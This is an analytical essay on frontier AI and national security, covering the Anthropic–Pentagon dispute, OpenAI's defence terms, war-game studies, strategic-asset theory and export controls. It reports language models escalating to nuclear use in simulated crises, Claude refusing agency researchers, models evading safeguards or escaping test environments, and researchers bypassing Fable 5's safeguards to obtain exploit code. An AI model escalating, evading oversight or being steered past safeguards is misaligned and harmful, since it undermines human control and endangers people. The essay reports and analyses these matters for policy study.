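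According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic remove its safeguards. He pointed out that the Pentagon was treating Claude as both a danger and essential. On 26 February he refused the Pentagon's terms.

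The next day, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal on 3 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's actions as a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. But Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the department's letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

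Hegseth had relied on two laws, which is why Anthropic has both won and lost in court.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | Against Anthropic, 8 April |
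| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Free speech claim | The government retaliated against Anthropic | Rejected |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, called the government's record "slim" and found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic lacked a hostile motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Claude might fail during an operation and cause deaths. The majority cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms.

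The second piece of evidence is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. Perhaps someone at the company explained the terms in answer to a question, and the Pentagon took that as an objection. A full record of the exchange would help settle this.

The rest of the government's evidence was mixed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after installation. The majority still thought that Anthropic could influence the model through training and updates, but almost any AI supplier could do the same, so this is a weak reason to exclude only one. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black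 box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That would apply equally to the eight companies with which the Pentagon had just reached agreements.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations backed the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before the formal finding and supplied the reasons afterwards. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree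 to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The request still appears to be pending in early December 2026, and the second designation remains in force.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that the department does not use Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks that Anthropic refuses. His statement does not rule out other uses. He also complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions far broader than the two exceptions Amodei described. The complaint has some basis, since Anthropic's general rules do forbid weapons design, but Amodei maintained that only the two exceptions were in dispute.

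### The terms that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company also said Anthropic should not have received the designation.

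The contract nevertheless allows use for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had resisted. It forbids the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules as they stood when the company signed. The published text gives a date for one Pentagon directive, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. A lawyer could argue that a later, looser policy would apply.

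The way OpenAI delivers the model is a more convincing protection. The model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the safeguards, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself. This is reasonable for a missile that has lost its radio link, but a weapon with a working connection could receive instructions from a model in the cloud. Cloud delivery also does not stop a model from proposing targets to a person.

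On 2 March, OpenAI added language to its agreement that prohibits the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially purchased data. According to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, Anthropic had been seeking a similar limit. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave unclear whether the prohibition applies when a search for foreigners also collects Americans' data. The agreement excludes intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement.

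In July, OpenAI published its Principles for National Security Partnerships, which also cover its existing Pentagon work. They rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions and uses of force without appropriate human judgement, and attempts to evade the law or oversight. They allow intelligence work and both offensive and defensive operations.

The principles permit more autonomy than the February prohibition on directing autonomous weapons might suggest. Human judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People need only make informed decisions about the type of target, area, duration and other conditions of use. Software that performs critical targeting functions receives "heightened scrutiny" rather than a ban. An officer could therefore approve a system that attacks any radar it finds in a set area over the next six hours, without approving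 each strike, if OpenAI's reviewers considered the officer's control adequate.

OpenAI says that the February restrictions are consistent with the principles, which can be true if "direct autonomous weapons" means acting without human limits of this kind. Whether they are consistent in practice will depend on individual decisions, which OpenAI plans to treat as precedents. It has promised to share the decisions within the company but has not committed to publishing them, so outsiders may be unable to check how the rules develop.

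### The Senate bill

OpenAI says Congress should set limits on the riskiest military uses of AI. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026, would instead require the Pentagon to collect more information about the security of its AI suppliers.

According to Vincent, the bill covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions. They would have to disclose their security measures, who has access to their models' weights, and any past cases of models evading safeguards or acting without instructions. They would have 72 hours to report serious incidents, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report worrying model behaviour after finding it material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still correct.

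These reports could be valuable because a model that ignores its instructions in a laboratory might also ignore them on a military network. However, the Pentagon would use the reports to learn about its suppliers, and the public would learn very little from them about the Pentagon itself. As Vincent describes it, the bill does not limit target selection or require commanders to record when they followed a model's advice.

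### How models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have studied models' judgement by having them play governments in a crisis. The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera and colleagues (2024). They created eight imaginary countries and had one language model run all of them for 14 turns. On each turn, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the results. The researchers tested five models, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

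All five models escalated at times, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their arsenals, and in rare cases a simulated country used nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. These models are now several generations old, and the experiment had no human players for comparison.

Later in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play out a crisis between the United States and China in teams, then gave the same game to language models. The models agreed with the experts on much of the general approach but could be more aggressive on particular choices. Their simulated teams also behaved much the same whether described as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to predict how an opponent will react.

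In 2025, Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. An officer may therefore get different advice about the same situation after changing suppliers or the country in the question.

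In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though attacks on cities and other strategic targets were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave in or withdrew. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Vincent also cites research that found a bias towards escalation under time pressure, which matters because defence officials want to use AI to speed up decisions.

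The results depend heavily on how researchers design a game. If the rules offer many ways to attack and reward winning, a model may treat nuclear weapons as game pieces. Its training text also contains far more stories about wars that happened than about crises officials quietly settled. Payne's 95% comes from only 21 games among three models, and it is good evidence about his game but not about the chance of nuclear use in a real crisis.

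In the war games, models play the head of state, but in the known military uses they prepare material for people, who have other advisers, legal duties and their own fear of war. There is no public evidence that any government has let a language model decide whether to launch an attack.

This objection is strong against predictions that chatbots will start a nuclear war, but weaker against the concern that models could influence a staff's options. If a planner asks for three courses of action and the model consistently omits the most cautious one, the commander may never consider it. Researchers could test this by giving similar groups of officers the same crisis, some with a model's draft options and some without, and comparing their choices. They would also need to vary the time allowed, since a careful officer with an hour might correct advice that they would accept if they had only two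 minutes.

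## Whether frontier AI is a strategic technology, a weapon or neither

In the first week of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that treated frontier AI as a strategic asset, and the Pentagon's technology chief spoke of AI companies releasing "cyber weapons". The two labels suggest different policies. Parts of frontier AI are strategic, and the models can serve as weapons in some tasks, mainly hacking. Neither fact is enough to show that governments should control the models as they control weapons.

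### Three separate claims

A technology is strategic if controlling it affects the relative power of states enough to justify governments doing what markets would not. It is weaponisable if someone can turn it into a means of causing harm, or an essential part of one. Governing a technology like a weapon means deciding in advance who may have it and refusing everyone else by default.

A technology can be strategic without being a weapon. Electricity was strategic for industrial powers around 1900, but no government controlled generators the way it controlled artillery. A technology that people can use as a weapon may also not need to be controlled like one. After hijackers used airliners to kill thousands of people in 2001, governments locked cockpit doors and screened passengers but did not restrict airliners as weapons.

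The argument that AI should be controlled like a weapon because it is strategic therefore needs two more premises. The models must be able to contribute to serious harm, and restricting access to them must work without unacceptable downsides.

### A test for strategic assets

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose that an asset is strategic if it has an important, rivalrous externality. An externality is an effect on people outside a transaction, which the company or military branch making the decision tends to neglect. It is rivalrous if it benefits or harms one country more than its rivals. Their formula is:

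Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

"Nationalization" here means how rivalrous the externality is, not state ownership. Because the factors are multiplied, a low score on one keeps the total low. An asset that scores 0.9 for importance, 0.9 for externality and 0.1 for nationalization has a strategic level of only about 0.08, although its average score is 0.63.

An army needs machine guns, but Ding and Dafoe do not count them as strategic, because most countries can easily make or buy them. Even nuclear weapons may score low on externality if governments already give them all the attention they need. The test identifies technologies that require a government to do something nobody else will, and these are not necessarily the most powerful ones.

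Ding and Dafoe describe three forms of strategic externality:

- **Cumulative:** early leaders build up advantages that keep others out. China's defence companies still trailed the leading makers of aircraft engines despite state support.
- **Infrastructure:** the benefits spread so widely that no single company or military branch invests enough. Germany's navy developed radar early but did not share its work with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected British bombers, but no fighters took off to meet them.
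- **Dependency:** a few suppliers control something that has few substitutes. Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, so Britain's blockade in the First World War badly hurt German production of explosives.

### Chips, weights and hosted access

The test gives different answers for the different parts of frontier AI.

| Asset | Main externality | How rivalrous? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
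| Advanced chips | Dependency, cumulative | Very | Strategic |
| Secret model weights | Cumulative | Very, until rivals catch up | Strategic for a limited time |
| Published model weights | Infrastructure | Hardly at all | Important but not strategic |
| Hosted access, for the country supplying it | Infrastructure | Partly, since foreign customers benefit too | Moderately strategic |
| Hosted access, for a country buying it | Dependency | Depends on the substitutes | Strategic if public services rely on one supplier |

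Chips are the clearest case of a strategic technology. Ding and Dafoe list integrated circuits as strategic from 1980 onwards. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips, so a war there could cut off buyers everywhere.

If foreign spies steal a model's secret weights, the developer loses some sales, but its country may lose a military advantage and face attacks by people using the model. The developer therefore has too little reason to pay for protection against a foreign intelligence service. The stolen weights lose much of their strategic value once an open-weight model matches their performance, which may take only months.

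Published model weights resemble publications in basic science, which Ding and Dafoe describe as important but not rivalrous. A government may still worry about how people use the weights, but they cannot give it an advantage over rivals who can download them too.

Wright (2021), in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)*, summarised Ding and Dafoe as concluding that AI "is not as strategic as you may think". Wright was writing before ChatGPT, and Ding and Dafoe argue that an asset's strategic level changes over time. The assessment still fits published weights well but no longer fits the chips and secret weights behind the leading models.

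### What makes a technology weaponisable

Four properties help to separate clear cases from doubtful ones:

- **Directness:** how few further steps, materials and decisions lie between the technology and the harm.
- **Marginal contribution:** how much more harm someone can do with the technology than with skilled people and ordinary tools.
- **Substitutes:** whether another available product would do nearly as well.
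- **Denial:** whether a government can keep the technology from the people it worries about.

Directness, contribution and substitutes show whether a technology is weaponisable. Denial shows whether weapon-style control would work.

| Technology | Directness | Marginal contribution | Substitutes | Can a government deny access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | High | Decisive for a bomb | Plutonium | Mostly |
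| Encryption | Low | Moderate, by hiding plans | Many | No, once someone publishes it |
| Satellite navigation | Medium | Large for cheap guided weapons | Rival systems, other guidance methods | Partly |
| Spreadsheets | Low | Small | Many | No |
| Frontier models for hacking | High | Much labour saved; extra harm unmeasured | Open-weight models, after a delay | For months |
| Frontier models for weapons engineering | Low to medium | Engineering time saved | Engineers, weaker models | For months |
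| Frontier models for translation, files and propaganda | Low | Large only for users who lack the skill | Older models | No |

Enriched uranium suits weapon-style control unusually well. Enrichment plants are expensive and hard to hide, and inspectors can measure the material. Even so, Pakistan and North Korea obtained bombs. Chips resemble uranium more than models do, because few factories make them and officials can count them. But chips have many more civilian uses than uranium.

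Encryption is the closest match for published model weights. Until 1996, the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies generally exported versions with deliberately weak keys. Supporters of the encryption program PGP got around the rules by exporting its source code as printed books and scanning them abroad. The government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000, but many web servers still supported the weak versions in 2015, when researchers showed how attackers could exploit them. The controls delayed the spread of encryption and left ordinary users less safe.

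Satellite navigation is more like a hosted model, because its operator can change the service. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately reduced the accuracy of civilian GPS to about 100 metres. But this control gives other countries a reason to build their own systems, as China did with BeiDou and the European Union with Galileo.

Governments can also overestimate how much a technology contributes to a weapons programme. In *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times columnist recalls worrying, along with President Clinton's technology export official, that the PlayStation 2 would help China model nuclear explosions. The console may have offered useful computing power, but a bomb programme had other ways to get it, and nobody could realistically have kept a mass-market toy out of China.

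By these measures, a frontier model is weaponisable for hacking, because an agent can itself carry out the attack on a victim's computer. The case is weaker for missile work such as the Yemeni group's, because people still have to build the missile. Biology is the hardest field to judge, because the possible harm is greatest and nobody has published a good measurement of how much the models add to expert work.

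### The deterrence argument

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the best-known comparison with nuclear weapons in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which had Pentagon contracts. They are mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Their argument has four steps:

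1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the system with disastrous results.
2. Rivals would see both outcomes as threats to their survival and would want to stop the project.
3. They could sabotage it by hacking or, as a last resort, attack its data centres.
4. Because states know this, they will avoid an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They also want governments to track advanced chips, protect model weights and keep dangerous abilities from terrorists.

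Whether the first step holds depends on how AI develops. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal says superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more computing power and data, as many leaders of frontier laboratories expect. He adds that other researchers are more sceptical.

The second step requires rivals to recognise when a project has become intolerable. A missile launch is visible, but a training run lasts for months and may look much like the previous one from outside. States could easily disagree about when a project had reached that point.

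Sabotage is possible, but it might delay a project by only a few months if the developer kept copies of its work. Bombing an American data centre would be an act of war against a nuclear power, so American leaders might not believe a threat to do so. A state that did believe the threat could hide its project or spread it over many sites instead of stopping.

None of the documented cases of state use involved AI close to as powerful as the first step of the deterrence argument assumes. The argument is a reason to watch very large computing projects, but it does not show that a government should treat today's models like nuclear weapons. The proposal to track chips has merit even without the argument.

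### Normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to redesign their work before they benefit from a new technology. On this view, impressive test results are weak evidence of how soon a technology will transform an economy.

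They also argue that trying to keep models away from bad actors will fail because knowledge of how to build the models spreads. In their view, strict control could also concentrate the technology in a few hands, making any single failure or abuse more dangerous. They would rather make society resilient, for example by helping defenders find software flaws and by strengthening existing regulators.

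Hospitals and government departments adopt AI slowly, but covert users face fewer obstacles. GTG-10007, which included at least two undergraduates, had no procurement office to slow it down. If attackers adopt AI within weeks while hospitals take years, the hospitals' slow adoption temporarily increases the danger. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's call for stronger defences, but it weakens any reassurance readers may take from their description of AI as "normal".

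Their case against denying access is weaker for advanced hacking, because defenders can use even a few months' delay to fix flaws.

A technology can also be both "normal" and "strategic". Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as an example of normal technology, and Ding and Dafoe list electricity from 1890 to 1920 as strategic.

### Whether inventors or adopters gain more power

Jeffrey Ding has since developed a theory of how general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of an economy, change the balance of power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains more from adopting such a technology widely than from inventing it or dominating one industry. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States spread new machine tools and manufacturing methods through many industries, helped by its many mechanical engineers.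 Japan later led in consumer electronics, but the United States made wider use of computers.

If Ding is right, schools that train competent AI engineers may matter more than having the best model a few months before rivals do. A government that restricts models heavily could even weaken itself by slowing adoption at home.

The evidence on which country leads in AI adoption is mixed. The Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika's *Скрытое преимущество США в сфере ИИ* summarises a Foreign Affairs essay arguing that the United States is ahead. American companies use cloud computing on average more than twice as much as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large as China's. Small Chinese hospitals that tried DeepSeek's models lacked the information systems to supply the necessary data.

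These figures measure readiness for AI more than use of it. One of them, a 2022 index of cloud services in 76 countries, placed China in the bottom half. It also ranked the United States 17th, so it is probably a poor guide to national power.

Ding's historical cases played out over decades and mostly concern economic growth. A spy agency can benefit from a better hacking tool within a month, even without a productive economy behind it. His theory could also fail if AI speeds up AI research so much that an early lead keeps growing. That would be an extreme form of Ding and Dafoe's cumulative logic.

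In *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Jim Mitre agrees that invention is not enough but focuses on a much shorter period. He reasons that private companies and universities will make most AI-driven discoveries and that these will spread rapidly, including to America's rivals, so the government will have little time to turn a discovery into a military or security advantage. He proposes a "conversion machine" of institutions that can spot useful breakthroughs and apply them before rivals do.

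This argument is most persuasive for software. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used program, a well-prepared agency can protect its networks within days. A new material for aircraft may need years of testing, and rivals will probably know about it by the time testing ends. Mitre expects relevant advances in materials science and biology as well as cybersecurity, so one institution may struggle to handle the different timescales.

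Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, argue that advanced AI has crossed a threshold from commercial software to technologies "viewed as strategic national assets". They link this to models escaping from test environments and argue for independent oversight. How people view a technology is weak evidence of whether it meets Ding and Dafoe's test. The case for oversight also doesn't depend on AI being strategic, since governments investigate air crashes whether or not airliners are strategic.

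### American export rules

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export control on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), exporters would have needed a licence for any destination, and officials would have started from a presumption of refusal.

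The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, limited this control to certain closed-weight models. That made sense, because a licence cannot protect something that anyone can download. But it also meant that a company needed a licence to send secret weights to a single foreign customer, though not to publish a model's weights openly.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the administration said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries. The administration did not formally repeal the rule until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

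The rule that repealed the control on weights also tightened the controls on chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not import. Exporters now need a licence if they know that covered chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can also come under the control if their use changes.

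The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. One Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Developers train frontier models on many thousands of such chips, so the limit is well below what the largest projects use.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the US government had previously advised companies that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The law firm therefore doubts that existing law clearly supports the new rule. As policy, though, controlling chips more tightly than weights meets both tests better than the 2025 rule did, because officials can count chips and find data centres.

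### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409 created a "covered frontier model" category based on a model's cyber abilities. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

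The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order presents AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. It compares the category with existing controls on dual-use goods such as lasers and sensors. It warns that voluntary review will leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

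Two days after Trump signed the order, the Pentagon's Emil Michael used stronger language, expressing concern about companies releasing "cyber weapons" such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). Yet he concluded only that companies had a responsibility to be careful, a much milder policy than governments normally apply to weapons.

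### Why Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days

Within two weeks, the government had used its export powers on a commercial AI model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but the restricted Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for everyone to comply. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government therefore caused the suspension but did not directly order Anthropic to cut off Americans.

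Sources other than Anthropic also provide good evidence of the government's role. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

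The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. No one has publicly reported that a foreign state used the method.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the exploit code. If this is correct, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it.

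The government did not publish its reasoning. It may have worried less about these flaws than about what else people would find, since researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards within three days and Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. That concern would be reasonable, but it would apply to any strong model with imperfect safeguards, and Anthropic believes no developer can make a model fully resistant.

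Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests, which CyberScoop expected to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) gives the length of the standoff as 18 days, which Bove (2026) rounds down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

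### Whether the order was lawful

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the Commerce Department's order. The department can place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

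Before Fable 5, the department had never used these powers to control an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code. Doing so also departed from its advice to companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power. The risk from Chinese or Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify cutting off civilians in countries such as Canada.

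A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government's withdrawal may have left the court little to decide, so the legal question could come up again with the next model.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic Export Controls Directive* (2026) reports speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The timing makes the suspicion understandable, but there is no public evidence for it, and the government lifted the controls in less than three weeks. A published standard would have made the suspicion easier to test. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if Congress sets up a fair and transparent process.

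The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* predicts that such interventions will become more frequent and suggests that governments could also stop companies from fully automating AI development. Much of the control is still informal. On 26 June another developer limited a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticised its "ad-hoc" strategy.

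The settlement also makes the government a less independent check on Anthropic, because the company promised to give officials its threat reports before publishing them. The agencies that issued the September advisory on distillation may therefore have already read Anthropic's report.

### Chinese and European practice

China regulates generative AI mainly as a source of public information. Since August 2023, companies offering services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment, register their algorithms and keep prohibited political content out of the answers. China also added some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation algorithms, to its list of restricted exports in 2020. Yet its leading developers freely publish model weights. Beijing evidently does not treat those weights as weapons, and it may gain influence when other countries build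 on them.

The European Union comes closest to ordinary regulation. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report major incidents. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the rescinded American rule, but crossing it triggers safety duties instead of a licence requirement. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

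### What each classification would require

| Policy | What has to be true | What the government has to do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Foreigners cannot easily get a substitute | Identify the end user and enforce the rules abroad | Lost sales; foreign countries build their own |
| Licensing | Officials can recognise a dangerous model before release | Set standards, test models and hear appeals | Delay, and an advantage for large companies |
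| Secrecy | Rivals would learn something important from publication | Classify research and vet staff | Outsiders cannot find mistakes |
| State ownership | Private control is more dangerous than state control | Buy or seize laboratories and keep their staff | Concentrated power and less competition |
| Ordinary regulation | Most harm depends on how people use the model | Set duties, investigate incidents and punish misuse | Action may come too late to prevent a disaster |

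A government that believed a model was comparable to a nuclear weapon would consider export controls too weak. After 1945, the US government kept much of the nuclear science secret and owned the country's fissile material, and did not allow private ownership until 1964. Doing the same with frontier AI would mean taking over companies whose products millions of people already use. No leading government treats current models this way, regardless of how its officials describe them.

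Secrecy is easier to introduce gradually. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that officials told the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its model evaluations. Withholding the evaluations might keep useful details from attackers, but it makes decisions like the one on Fable 5 much harder for outsiders to judge.

The evidence best supports treating different parts of the technology differently. Chips suit export controls because they are scarce and countable. A short period of restricted release makes sense for models with advanced hacking abilities if defenders use the time to fix flaws and the law sets out when the restriction ends. Ordinary regulation is a better fit for most other uses, including much of the surveillance and propaganda that states already carry out with older models.

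## How claims of foreign use create pressure to accelerate

A published case of foreign misuse can add to the pressure on governments and companies to develop or deploy AI faster, or with fewer precautions, because a rival might get ahead. The same case can also support tighter controls or a slower pace. In 2025 and 2026, American officials cited foreign use as a reason to stay ahead, but their main policies for building faster came before the best-known cases. The government actions most closely tied to particular cases were hearings, warnings and restrictions.

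### From a published case to a decision

A reported case of foreign use influences policy in several steps, each of which needs its own evidence: a developer publishes a report, journalists cover it, an official uses it in an argument, and a government or company makes a choice it would not otherwise have made.

| Step | Evidence that it happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Report to press coverage | Articles that name the report | A separate leak or source |
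| Coverage to political claim | A speech, letter or post that names the case | Classified intelligence, or a view the official already held |
| Political claim to policy | Drafts or legal reasons that cite the case; a change of plan after publication | Trade, military or electoral motives |
| Report to company choice | Policy text or internal papers that cite the case | Commercial competition |

The last two steps are the hardest to establish, because governments and companies rarely publish their drafts. Timing can rule out a report as the cause of an earlier decision, but a decision made soon after a report may already have been in preparation for months.

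The political response to a claim of foreign use is easiest to trace for GTG-1002, the automated espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded on X that AI regulation should become a national priority immediately. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, replied that Murphy was being played by people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence. The House Homeland Security Committee then asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to testify about the campaign, and his colleague Logan Graham appeared at a hearing that December. The case led to a call for regulation and a hearing, neither of which sped up AI development.

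The clearest argument that foreign use calls for acceleration came a year later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports a stronger claim from him, that any AI attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". He does not name a particular attack in either account.

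The documented cases contradict the stronger claim. The attackers in GTG-1002 and the suspected Russian group that stole from Ukraine's drone suppliers both used Claude, and state-backed hackers from four countries used Google's Gemini. Some attackers, including the makers of the LAMEHUG malware, have used Chinese models, but American models appear in more of the published cases, partly because American developers publish most of the reports.

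Bessent's remedy would work against some threats. If American laboratories find software flaws first and help defenders fix them, a lead of a few months can protect many organisations. But a lead does not protect against a hacker who has an account with the leading company. A faster public release could help that hacker, unless the safeguards improve as quickly as the model.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and precautions slow them down. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

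A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that everyone knows every team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. Armstrong and colleagues find that:

Leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e

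Chance of disaster = 1 − leader's safety

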